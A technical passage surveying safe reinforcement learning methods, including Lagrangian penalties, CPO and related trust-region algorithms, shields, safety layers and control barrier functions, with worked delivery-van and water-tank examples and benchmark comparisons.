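Adjusting the penalty weight automatically avoids the difficult choice of a fixed weight, but it requires choosing a starting weight and a step size. Belouadah and colleagues varied both. With PPO-Lagrangian, a high starting weight often produced overly cautious policies, while a low one could lead to long constraint violations or oscillation. The step size also strongly affected the size of the oscillations. CSPO reached similar final results for starting weights from 0.001 to 0.05, but at 0.1 it became too cautious and used only part of the allowed cost.

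A starting value that suits one task may be much too high or too low for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on trained models in five environments. The largest value that kept the return above three quarters of its unpenalised level was 1 in a simple maze-like task, 10 in two robot tasks and 30 in two others.

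Part of the difficulty is that a large λ also makes the policy's gradient large, so the policy changes too abruptly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) avoids this by maximising

(J − λJ_C) / (1 + λ).

For a fixed λ, dividing the penalised objective by 1 + λ does not change the best policy. At λ = 20, the return has a weight of 1/21 and the cost a weight of 20/21, so a large λ shifts the emphasis towards safety without multiplying the size of each step by 20.

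## Limiting each update: trust regions, projections and barriers

An adjustable penalty responds to a violation only after it has happened. A learner can instead predict, before each update, which policies will satisfy the constraints, and choose only among those. This prediction is difficult because all the learner's data come from the current policy.

### What old data reveal about a new policy

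Let V^π(s) be the expected return of policy π from state s, and let A^π(s, a) be action a's advantage over π's average in that state. Let ρ_π(s) be the share of discounted time that π spends in s. For any two policies π and π′, the performance difference identity is

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A^π(s, a) ], with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′.

Achiam and colleagues credit it to Sham Kakade and John Langford. The identity follows from summing γᵗ(rₜ + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) − V^π(sₜ)) over all steps of any run of π′. Every V^π term cancels except the first, leaving the run's return minus V^π(s₀). On average, each bracket equals the advantage of the action taken. The same identity holds for costs, with a cost advantage A_C in place of A.

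The identity depends on which states the new policy visits, but the learner has no data on that, so it draws states from ρ_π instead. The result, called a surrogate, matches the true difference to first order for small changes in the policy.

The version of the delivery example with a garage shows the size of the error. Suppose that the van has always driven slowly, so J = 60 and it has never seen the garage. The fast route has an advantage of 2.92 and a cost advantage of 0.2 crashes. (A van that had never driven fast would have no data from which to estimate these numbers, so assume that somebody supplies them.)

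| New chance of the fast route | Predicted return | True return | Predicted crashes | True crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.92 | 62.87 | 0.20 | 0.196 |
| 0.25 | 67.30 | 66.99 | 0.50 | 0.478 |
| 1 | 89.20 | 84.75 | 2.00 | 1.69 |

The predictions are too high because they leave out the time in the garage, when the van can neither earn nor crash. The error in the predicted return grows roughly with the square of the policy change, rising from 0.05 to 0.31 when the change is two and a half times as large. Old data therefore give good predictions only for nearby policies.

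### Trust regions

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, maximises the surrogate within a small distance of the current policy π_k:

max E[ A(s, a) ], with s from ρ_k and a from π, subject to average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ.

A bad update can ruin a neural network policy, and the policy may not recover because it also collects the data for the next update. Achiam and colleagues note that trust region steps usually improve the return at every update, although the theory doesn't strictly guarantee it.

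Limiting the size of each update does not make a policy feasible. In the original delivery example, a van that starts at p = 0.1 with δ = 0.01 moves to about 0.145, then 0.197, then 0.255, so the third small step takes it past the limit of 0.25. After about 17 updates, it drives fast on almost every trip.

PPO, the successor to TRPO, replaces the explicit KL limit with clipping. If r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

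min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) moves r to the nearer end of the interval if it lies outside. An action with a positive advantage gives no reason to raise r above 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage gives no reason to lower r below 1 − ε. PPO needs only ordinary gradients, which makes it cheaper than TRPO.

However, clipping only loosely limits each update. When p = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the fast trips stop raising p at 0.12. But the slow trips are slightly worse than average, so they keep raising p until the probability of driving slowly has fallen from 0.9 to 0.72. Fully maximising the clipped objective would therefore raise p to 0.28 and break the crash limit in a single update. The early stopping rule in PPO-Lagrangian guards against such jumps.

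### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO adds the predicted cost to the trust region problem. Each update solves

max E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_C(s, a) ] ≤ d and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ,

where both expectations take states from ρ_k and actions from the new policy. The learner can estimate everything here from the data that it already has.

Solving this exactly for a neural network is too expensive, so CPO approximates it near the current weights θ_k. Let x = θ − θ_k be the change in the weights, g the gradient of the surrogate return, b the gradient of the predicted cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the current excess over the limit. The return and cost are approximately linear in x. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at x = 0, so its leading term is quadratic, with a matrix H called the Fisher information matrix. The problem becomes

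max gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

With a multiplier λ for the cost limit and another, β, for the KL limit, the solution is

x = (1/β) H⁻¹(g − λb).

When both limits bind, the multipliers have a closed form. Writing q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b,

β = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and λ = (r + βc)/s.

CPO calculates λ from scratch at every update, so in the original van example λ is 20 as soon as the policy reaches the limit, and the van doesn't have to keep crashing for λ to rise to that value.

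Taking the weather into account shows more clearly what the update does. Suppose that half of the deliveries fall on dry days and half on wet days, and that the fast route causes a crash with probability 0.1 on dry days and 0.3 on wet days. A van that takes the fast route a quarter of the time in any weather has an expected return of 7 and is exactly at its limit of 0.05 expected crashes. CPO calculates a penalty of 16 per crash. With this penalty, the fast route adds 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 on dry days and 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 on wet days. With δ = 0.01, the update raises the probability of taking the fast route to 0.332 on dry days and lowers it to 0.223 on wet days. Expected crashes stay at 0.05, while the expected return rises to 7.11. Further updates continue along the constraint boundary until the van takes the fast route on every dry day and no wet day, which gives an expected return of 8 with the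 same number of expected crashes.

Three practical steps complete the algorithm:

- **Inverting H.** A network with thousands of weights has a matrix H with millions of entries. CPO never inverts it, and instead uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b.
- **Line search.** The approximations may produce a step that breaks one of the original limits. CPO checks the proposed policy against the sampled estimates and shortens the step until it passes.
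- **Recovery.** The smallest KL divergence that brings the cost back to its limit is about c²/(2s). If this exceeds δ while the policy is over the limit, no policy in the trust region is feasible. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the largest allowed step that reduces cost, x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b.

A van at p = 0.5 would need recovery. If we ignore the line search, three recovery updates would take it to about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and an ordinary update would then take it to 0.25. It would break the limit throughout the first three updates, because returning sooner would mean leaving the trust region.

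### What the guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues present CPO as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for constrained problems to guarantee that the policy nearly satisfies the constraints at every iteration. The guarantee comes from bounding the error in the predicted cost. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities.

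1. The new policy visits different states from the old one. The total absolute difference between ρ_π′ and ρ_π is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies.
2. Let ε_C be the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The prediction is then wrong by at most 2γε_C/(1 − γ)² times the average distance.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so its average is at most √(δ/2).

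Together these give

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the last term is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound at these settings. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments. With the same ε_C, the bound then allows the discounted cost to exceed its limit by about 563, when the largest possible cost is 200.

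To promise an excess of at most 1 with γ = 0.99 and the same ε_C, δ would have to be about 0.0000005, some 20,000 times smaller. (A smaller step would usually reduce ε_C as well, but not reliably. The KL limit applies to an average over states, while ε_C comes from the worst state.)

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every difference between the policies leads to the worst possible states. For the van with the garage, moving from p = 0 to p = 0.25 produces an error of 0.02 crashes. The total variation bound allows an error of 2.25, which exceeds even the 1.69 discounted crashes of a van that always drives fast.

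Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that, starting from a feasible policy, is guaranteed not to lower the return or break the cost limit. It subtracts a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence from the predicted return and adds another multiple of it to the predicted cost. When γ is close to 1, these multiples are so large that the policy would barely move, so CPO uses a fixed trust region instead. The fixed trust region doesn't carry the same guarantee, so any confidence in CPO has to come from experiments.

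### Circle and Gather

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated robots: a point, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the circle had a radius of 10 or 15, but the safe region extended only 2.5 or 3 units to either side of a line through the circle's centre. In the Gather task, the robot received a reward of 10 for each apple and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. Strict limits allowed the point robot to touch an average of 0.1 bombs per episode and the ant 0.2, with eight bombs on the map. The humanoid attempted only the Circle task.

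The experiments compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region steps, and with TRPO without any constraint. TRPO's policies broke the limits, so the limits did restrict behaviour. CPO brought the measured cost almost directly to the limit in all five experiments and held it there. The primal-dual method often corrected too much or too little. With the point robot, starting the primal-dual method's multiplier at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the return.

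CPO benefited from large amounts of data in the experiments, with 50,000 or 100,000 steps per update. For the point robot in Gather, that is over 3,000 short episodes, enough to estimate the average number of bombs to within about 0.005. In most of the experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added a learned estimate of future danger to the cost, which gave CPO a safety margin. Without this addition, CPO came close to keeping the true cost within the limit, but less reliably.

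CPO was sensitive to how it estimated costs. The standard setting, which worked for the point robot, made the cost gradient b far too large with the ant and the humanoid, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. The researchers found a different setting by trial.

### Projecting the update

Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), from 2020, handles the reward and the constraint in separate steps. It first takes a TRPO step that ignores the cost, then moves to the closest policy, measured by KL divergence, that satisfies the cost limit.

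In the weather example, the TRPO step raises the chance of driving fast to 0.311 in both kinds of weather. The projection then lowers it to 0.287 in the dry and 0.238 in the wet. The policy moves in the same direction as under CPO but less than half as far, and the return rises to 7.05 instead of 7.11. PCPO uses most of its trust region on an increase in speed that the projection cancels. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that projection methods are often too conservative to be practical. However, PCPO needs no separate recovery rule, because its projection also works when the current policy is outside the feasible set.

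*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) presents a newer method, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), which projects gradients instead of policies. CCPO compares the direction that raises return fastest with the direction that lowers risk fastest. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then combines what remains. With expected crashes as the risk, the van's directions are (2, 2) and (−0.05, −0.15), with the dry-day value first and the wet-day value second. After projection they are (1.2, −0.4), which raises return without changing crashes, and (0.05, −0.05), which reduces crashes without changing return. CCPO's mixture lowers the wet-day probability by about 0.06 for every 0.1 it adds to the dry-day one, so return rises and crashes fall.

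The method itself uses a different risk measure, which lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if the policy never becomes unsafe. If danger is binary, this measure equals the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. Hao and colleagues prove that when the directions for improving return and reducing risk conflict, every update between them improves both, given exact gradients and a small enough step. On an emergency braking problem with a known optimum, they report that CCPO stayed feasible in every state they tested and came within 1.05% of the best value on average. They also report few violations on four other control problems.

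CCPO does not allow for a tolerated level of risk, though. In the original van example, the only way to earn more is to crash more, so the two directions are exactly opposite and nothing remains after the projection. The algorithm then follows the risk direction, and the van learns to drive slowly every time. That suits braking, where any collision is unacceptable, but it would leave the fleet owner's tolerance of 0.05 crashes unused.

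### Solving for the policy before the weights

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, attribute CPO's errors to three sources: a limited sample of runs, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inversion of H. Their method, FOCOPS, avoids the last two. It solves CPO's problem over all policies, including those that the network can't represent, because this version has a nearly explicit solution:

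π*(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp( (A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a)) / β ).

Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely, and actions with a high cost advantage become less likely. For the original van, the formula adds (4 − 0.2λ)/β to log(p/(1 − p)), so p does not change when λ has its correct value of 20. The algorithm then trains the network to match π*, using ordinary gradients and leaving out any state in which the new policy has already moved too far from the old one.

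Calculating the formula's two multipliers exactly is impractical in large problems, so Zhang and colleagues fix β by tuning and adjust λ after each round according to the measured excess. As in the primal-dual methods, λ therefore lags behind changes in the policy. CPO's worst-case bound applies to π* with the exact multipliers, not to the network's approximation of π* that the robot follows.

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) keeps the exact calculation. Its method, CVPO, samples a set of actions in each state and finds both multipliers by solving a small convex problem. It then trains the network on the reweighted actions, within a trust region. Because CVPO learns from stored data as well as new runs, it needs far less experience than methods that learn only from the current policy. The paper reports up to 1,000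 times better sample efficiency, measured by the constraint cost incurred during training as well as the number of steps.

### Barriers and reshaped trust regions

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), also from 2020, adds a logarithmic barrier, (1/τ) log(d − J_C), to PPO's objective. The logarithm is undefined when J_C exceeds the limit d, so IPO needs a feasible starting policy and cannot recover if a noisy update leaves the feasible set. Sun and colleagues add that the barrier's strength is hard to choose and that the resulting policy falls short of the best feasible one. Yang and colleagues later used the same barrier in their preemptive penalty, but extended it in a straight line beyond the limit.

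*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) moves the barrier from the objective into the measure of distance between policies. Its method, C-TRPO, changes that measure so that the trust region contains only safe policies. One way to do this is to add to the KL divergence a term that becomes infinite when the remaining allowance reaches zero. If u is the van's allowance under the old policy and u′ under the new one, a suitable term is u′/u − 1 − log(u′/u). With δ = 0.01, no single update can then use more than about 13% of the remaining allowance. At p = 0.197, where an ordinary trust region would let the van cross the limit, the next policy can go only as far as p = 0.204. The van approaches 0.25 in ever smaller steps without reaching it. C-TRPO leaves the objective unchanged, so it does not hold the final policy at a fixed distance from the limit as IPO's barrier does.

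Milosevic and colleagues describe the method as guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training, but their experiments show only reduced violations, along with competitive returns. Estimation error probably explains the gap. The trust region excludes unsafe policies only if their costs are known, and in practice the algorithm has to estimate those costs from a limited number of runs.

### Safety Gym and later comparisons

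In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. On these tasks, methods with an adjustable penalty reportedly kept to the cost limits better than CPO, whose lead author was also Achiam. Liu, Cen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that approximation errors can lead to poor constraint satisfaction.

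If CPO's approximations were the main problem, FOCOPS should keep to limits better than CPO does. Sun and colleagues provide a rough check by comparing several methods on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer collection of the same kind, with a cost limit of 25 and ten million training steps. Their own method, FCPO, maximises the surrogate return minus σ times any predicted excess over the limit, within a trust region. If σ is larger than the correct multiplier and CPO's problem has a solution, FCPO's problem has the same solution. FCPO's problem still makes sense when no policy in the trust region is feasible, so the method needs no separate recovery step. In the van example, any σ above 20 is large enough.

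| Task | CPO: return, cost | FOCOPS: return, cost | PID multiplier: return, cost | FCPO: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 87.0, 15.0 | 64.2, 84.1 | 86.6, 46.9 | 96.2, 13.7 |
| Car, circle | 37.3, 64.7 | 37.9, 92.1 | 35.6, 35.0 | 38.7, 16.1 |
| Point robot, goals | 20.0, 26.5 | 16.7, 29.3 | 9.4, 28.6 | 21.3, 29.8 |
| Car, goals | 22.5, 30.3 | 19.8, 30.8 | 12.2, 24.6 | 24.0, 31.4 |
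| Ant | 3,031, 14.3 | 3,035, 13.9 | 3,271, 30.0 | 3,336, 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,844, 21.0 | 2,875, 0.5 | 3,002, 2.2 | 3,053, 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 39.5, 26.7 | 44.6, 25.2 | 41.3, 23.2 | 147.4, 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388, 0.2 | 5,934, 20.4 | 6,408, 36.5 | 6,620, 5.9 |

FOCOPS exceeded the limit on five tasks and CPO on four, so avoiding two of CPO's three sources of error didn't improve compliance here. This doesn't rule out the approximations as a cause of violations, because FOCOPS also went back to a delayed multiplier. The penalty method in the table, a PID multiplier, also exceeded the limit on five tasks, so the result reported for Safety Gym doesn't hold on these tasks.

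FCPO had the highest return on every task and stayed within the cost limit on six, but exceeded it on both goal tasks, where its cost was higher than CPO's. Each figure comes from only one training run, tested with ten random seeds. CPO's results for the car on the circle are identical to those of another method, P3O, so one of the two entries is probably a mistake.

In the tests, each robot also always took its most likely action instead of sampling from its policy. This doubled FCPO's return for the point robot on the circle, from about 48 in training to 96. But training constrained the cost of the random policy, and the deterministic policy's cost may be quite different. For example, a van that had learned to take the fast route a quarter of the time would take the slow route in every test.

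Whether CPO stays within the cost limit also depends on how long it trains. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) ran it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the same limit of 25 but only one to three million steps, and its average cost exceeded the limit on six of them. The ant's cost was 35.2 after one million steps, compared with 14.3 after ten million in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. HalfCheetah's was 30.4, compared with 21.0. Liu, Zhang and Cong acknowledge that methods like CPO, which discard their data after each update, may need more experience to settle. CVPO, which reuses its data, stayed within the limit on seven of the same tasks and exceeded it by 0.1 on the eighth, but its return on the humanoid was only about half that of most of the other methods.

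Their own method, SGPC, adds a local correction to a multiplier method that learns from stored data. Whenever the learned cost estimate for the policy's action is too high, the algorithm tries a few dozen random variations of the action, picks a nearby one with a lower predicted violation, and trains the policy towards it. A separate multiplier sets the strength of this correction. It rises while the algorithm keeps finding such variations and doesn't fall when the policy becomes safe, so the correction returns at full strength if the policy crosses the limit again. The correction affects only training, so the robot always carries out the action its policy chose.

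Liu, Zhang and Cong added SGPC to two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, and trained each version five times. With SGPC, both algorithms kept their average cost below 25 on all eight tasks. The gain was largest on Walker2d, where SAC had a return of 921 and a cost of 27.1 with an ordinary multiplier, and a return of 2,831 and a cost of 1.5 with SGPC. In navigation, SGPC kept the cost well below the limit. On the task where a car must reach goals, it cut the cost from 25.9 to 13.0 but lowered the return from 34.8 to 31.8.

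## Using prior knowledge: demonstrations, teachers and filters on actions

The methods so far mostly estimate from experience how dangerous each action is, so they have to meet some dangers before they can avoid them. In the taxonomy of García and Fernández, methods that alter exploration draw mainly on outside knowledge instead: a good starting policy, recorded demonstrations, or a teacher who advises the learner as it goes. (A smaller group uses a measure of risk to decide how often to try each action.)

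These kinds of knowledge restrict the policy to different degrees. A starting policy leaves Γ unchanged and only affects where the search begins. A teacher can overrule some actions. A filter prevents any policy from carrying out unsafe actions.

### Starting from a good policy

A helicopter can't recover by itself from a crash, so random exploration is a poor way to learn to fly one. Martín H. and Lope won the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies and repeatedly varies them. Their first population included neural networks that copied error-free teachers, and the algorithm could change these only slightly. The competition scored only performance after learning, but García and Fernández say the method also reduced crashes during learning.

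Pieter Abbeel and colleagues used demonstrations to move trial and error from a real helicopter to a model. They recorded a teacher's flights, fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics to the recordings, searched for a good policy in the model, and then tested that policy on the helicopter. The policy can outperform the teacher, but the quality of the demonstrations still limits its performance.

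Neither method keeps later exploration safe. A helicopter that starts with a perfect policy but takes a random action 1% of the time takes about ten random actions in every 1,000 steps. Some of them lead to states that no teacher ever visited, where the initial knowledge gives no guidance. Learning also changes the policy itself. The van that began at a cautious p = 0.1 crossed its crash limit after three small updates, because the reward favoured the fast route and nothing tied the van to its starting policy. (A penalty on the KL divergence from that policy would tie it.)

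### Teachers who can step in

A human or automatic teacher can take over when the learner gets into difficulty, but the method has to decide when that is. In an early method by Jeffery Clouse, the learner asks for help when its highest and lowest action values are close together, which suggests that it hasn't learned which action is best. This works badly in a maze, where most actions really do have similar values because a wrong turn adds only a few steps.

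García and Fernández's own method, PI-SRL, measures the distance from the current state to the nearest state the learner already knows, and the teacher chooses the action when that distance exceeds a threshold. They found that switching abruptly at a threshold can bring the teacher in too late, so a later version makes the teacher gradually more likely to intervene as the distance grows. Other methods let a person decide when to intervene. In one, a human watches a robot and presses a joystick button to punish it and take control. This requires no measure of risk, but the person has to watch the robot constantly.

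*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives a takeover rule with a guarantee. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes that action and a known prior policy handles the rest:

cost so far + γᵗ Q_C(sₜ, aₜ) < d.

The rule works as a filter on the learner's actions. If the inequality holds, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the prior policy acts. Suppose the limit d is 5 and the run has already cost 3. Ignoring discounting, an action with an estimated future cost of 1.5 goes ahead, while one with an estimate of 2.5 does not. If the uncertainty estimates from the algorithm's model of the environment are correct, and some further assumptions hold, every training episode stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

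### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a filter from an abstraction of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic. The abstraction is a coarse model that lists the environment's possible responses to each action but not their probabilities.

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner has to find out which water levels save energy while following these rules.

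A safe level is not enough, because the valve may already have committed the tank to an overflow. The shield therefore needs the largest set of states from which safety can be maintained forever, which a computer finds by working backwards:

1. Let W₀ contain every state that obeys the rule now.
2. Let W₁ contain the states in W₀ that have at least one action after which the next state is certain to be in W₀, whatever the inflow and outflow turn out to be.
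3. Repeat the second step with W₁ in place of W₀, and so on, until a round removes nothing.

The final set W is called the winning region because the problem is treated as a game against the environment. For example, the level of a 10-litre tank, measured in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 9. The level changes by 0, 1 or 2 each second when the valve is open, and by 0 or −1 when it is closed. The state consists of the level, the valve's position and the number of seconds the valve must still stay in that position.

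| Valve | Levels in W₀ | Levels in W₁ | Levels in W₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must stay open for two more seconds | 1–9 | 1–7 | 1–5 |
| Must stay open for one more second | 1–9 | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| Must stay closed for two more seconds | 1–9 | 2–9 | 3–9 |
| Must stay closed for one more second | 1–9 | 2–9 | 2–9 |
| Free to switch | 1–9 | 1–9 | 1–9 |

The first round keeps the state with level 6 and two more seconds of open valve, because the level can reach at most 8 in the next second. But the first round removes the state with level 8 and one more second of open valve, because the level could then reach 10. The second round therefore removes the level 6 state as well. A third round changes nothing.

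The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in W. A closed valve that is free to switch must open at level 1, may open or stay closed at levels 2 and 3, and must stay closed from level 4 up. An open one must stay open up to level 3, may stay open or close from 4 to 7, and must close at 8 or 9. The same arithmetic explains the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed for the full tank. It never opens the valve above level 93, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. When the water runs low, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because three seconds with the valve closed can remove 3 litres.

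If no safe action exists, the designer finds out before the system runs. For example, in a 7-litre tank whose level must stay between 1 and 6 litres, opening the valve could always cause an overflow, while keeping it closed could eventually run the tank dry. The computation then removes every state, so no shield is possible.

If the abstraction is correct, the shield enforces the rule from the first step of training. It also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then break the rule. If the abstraction is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the real inflow reached 3 litres per second, a valve that opened at level 3 could raise the small tank to 12. The shield does not guard against this, because the computation counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system.

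A shield also can't allow risk up to a chosen limit, because it doesn't use probabilities. Under the rule "never crash", it blocks the van's fast route however small the probability of a crash.

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. If it supplies a list of safe actions beforehand, the learner faces an MDP with fewer actions, so any algorithm that converges for ordinary MDPs still converges, provided that its input includes the shield's state. If the shield corrects actions afterwards, the designer can assign the rejected action either a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

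Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a robot in a grid of 15 by 9 squares that had to visit two regions in order without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. Only unshielded robots incurred penalties for collisions. The only shielded robots to find the best path were those that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected their choice. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about surfacing but didn't change the score.

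### Safety layers

A shield of this kind works through a finite list of states and actions, but a robot that can apply any force within a range has infinitely many actions. For such cases, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer after the policy network that replaces the network's output at every step with the nearest safe action.

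Let c(s) be a measurable quantity that must stay below a limit C, such as the temperature in a data centre. A small neural network g learns how strongly each part of the action affects it over one step:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

The prediction is linear in the action a, although g can depend on the state in a complicated way. If the policy proposes μ, the layer looks for the action closest to μ that satisfies the limit:

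min ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ C.

This has an explicit solution:

λ = max(0, (c(s) + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg) and a = μ − λg.

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. If the action would not exceed the limit, λ is zero and the action passes unchanged. Suppose the data centre is at 24°C with a limit of 25°C, the action sets the extra load on two rows of servers, and g = (0.6, 0.8). A proposed load of (2, 1) would raise the temperature to 26°C. The excess is 1 and gᵀg is 1, so λ = 1 and the corrected load is (1.4, 0.2), which leads to exactly 25°C. The second row loses more load because it produces more heat per unit of load. With several limits, the layer calculates λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is correct only if at most one limit requires a correction at a time, which is a reasonable assumption for a robot with one nearest obstacle.

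The designer needs only a log of single steps from any policy, not a model of the system. Variety in the log matters more than how accurately the network fits it. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each episode instead of drawing a new one at every step, the network predicted better but the safety layer worked less well.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on two tasks in which a ball follows a target inside a box and two in which a spaceship has to reach a target without touching the walls. For each task, they trained g on 1,000 episodes of random actions. They then added the layer to a standard algorithm, DDPG, and ran training ten times per task. None of the 40 runs had any violations. They also tried penalising the reward near the walls, with six different margins, but every margin led to many violations. On the spaceship tasks, DDPG learned a good policy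 only with the safety layer, because without it the episodes kept ending at a wall before the ship found the target.

The count of zero covers only the training after the random episodes, and those episodes ended whenever the ball or ship broke a limit. It is also an experimental result. Dalal and colleagues prove only that the formula solves the linear problem, so the corrected action can still be unsafe if the linear prediction is wrong. Wachi and colleagues nonetheless list the safety layer among the methods that guarantee safety during training.

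The layer also checks only the next step. A fast spaceship may be unable to stop in time even if its next position is within the limits, so the researchers set each limit slightly inside the real boundary to leave room for braking. The proof assumes that a safe action exists. The formula does not account for the engines' thrust range, and the layer has no fallback if the corrected thrust is more than the engines can deliver.

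### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function deals with momentum through a better measure of danger. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so the state can't cross the boundary. If noise pushes the state outside, h is negative and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the state back.

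For a system that acts in discrete steps, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, use the condition

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₜ), with η between 0 and 1.

If a car has a safety margin of 10 metres and η is 0.2, it can use up at most 2 metres in the next step and, if it does, 1.6 in the one after. After ten steps, at least 1.07 metres remain. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes using the same parameter to adjust how the filter intervenes. At η = 1 the filter only checks that the next state is in the safe set, while values near zero make it intervene early and gently.

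The margin h must account for more than the distance to an obstacle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from a wall it has no safe action, even though its distance is positive. A suitable h is the distance minus the braking distance, v²/(2b) for speed v and deceleration b. In this example, h is 30 − 40 = −10 metres. Such formulas are easy to find for a car on a straight road but difficult for most other systems. The designer needs a valid h as well as a model of the dynamics, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such an h.

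Given h, the filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the condition, as a safety layer does. The safety layer uses the same condition with h = C − c(s) and η = 1, but nobody has checked whether the system can remain in the set where h is positive.

RL-CBF, an algorithm by Cheng and colleagues, starts from a rough model and estimates the model's error from data, together with a confidence interval. The filter requires the barrier condition to hold even if the error is at the unfavourable end of this interval. Cheng and colleagues prove that, if an action meeting this requirement always exists, the state stays in the safe set with high probability. However, a 95% confidence interval applies to one state at a time, so the chance that at least one error falls outside its interval grows with the number of steps, although such an error need not lead to a violation.

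Filtering affects learning because the algorithm updates a policy that differs from the one in use. If the policy's action would hit an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update still starts from the uncorrected policy. RL-CBF therefore trains a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and adds its output to the policy's, so that learning continues from the safe, corrected behaviour.

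In one test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The initial model overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. TRPO and DDPG went far outside the safe range while learning without the filter, but with it they never left the range and learned faster. At first the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the range, but by the end of training the policy balanced it upright and the filter no longer had to correct its actions. In a second test, the algorithms controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep at least 2 metres from the others. There were no violations with the filter, while almost all trials without it had collisions. DDPG never learned to drive efficiently, but it still drove safely with the filter.

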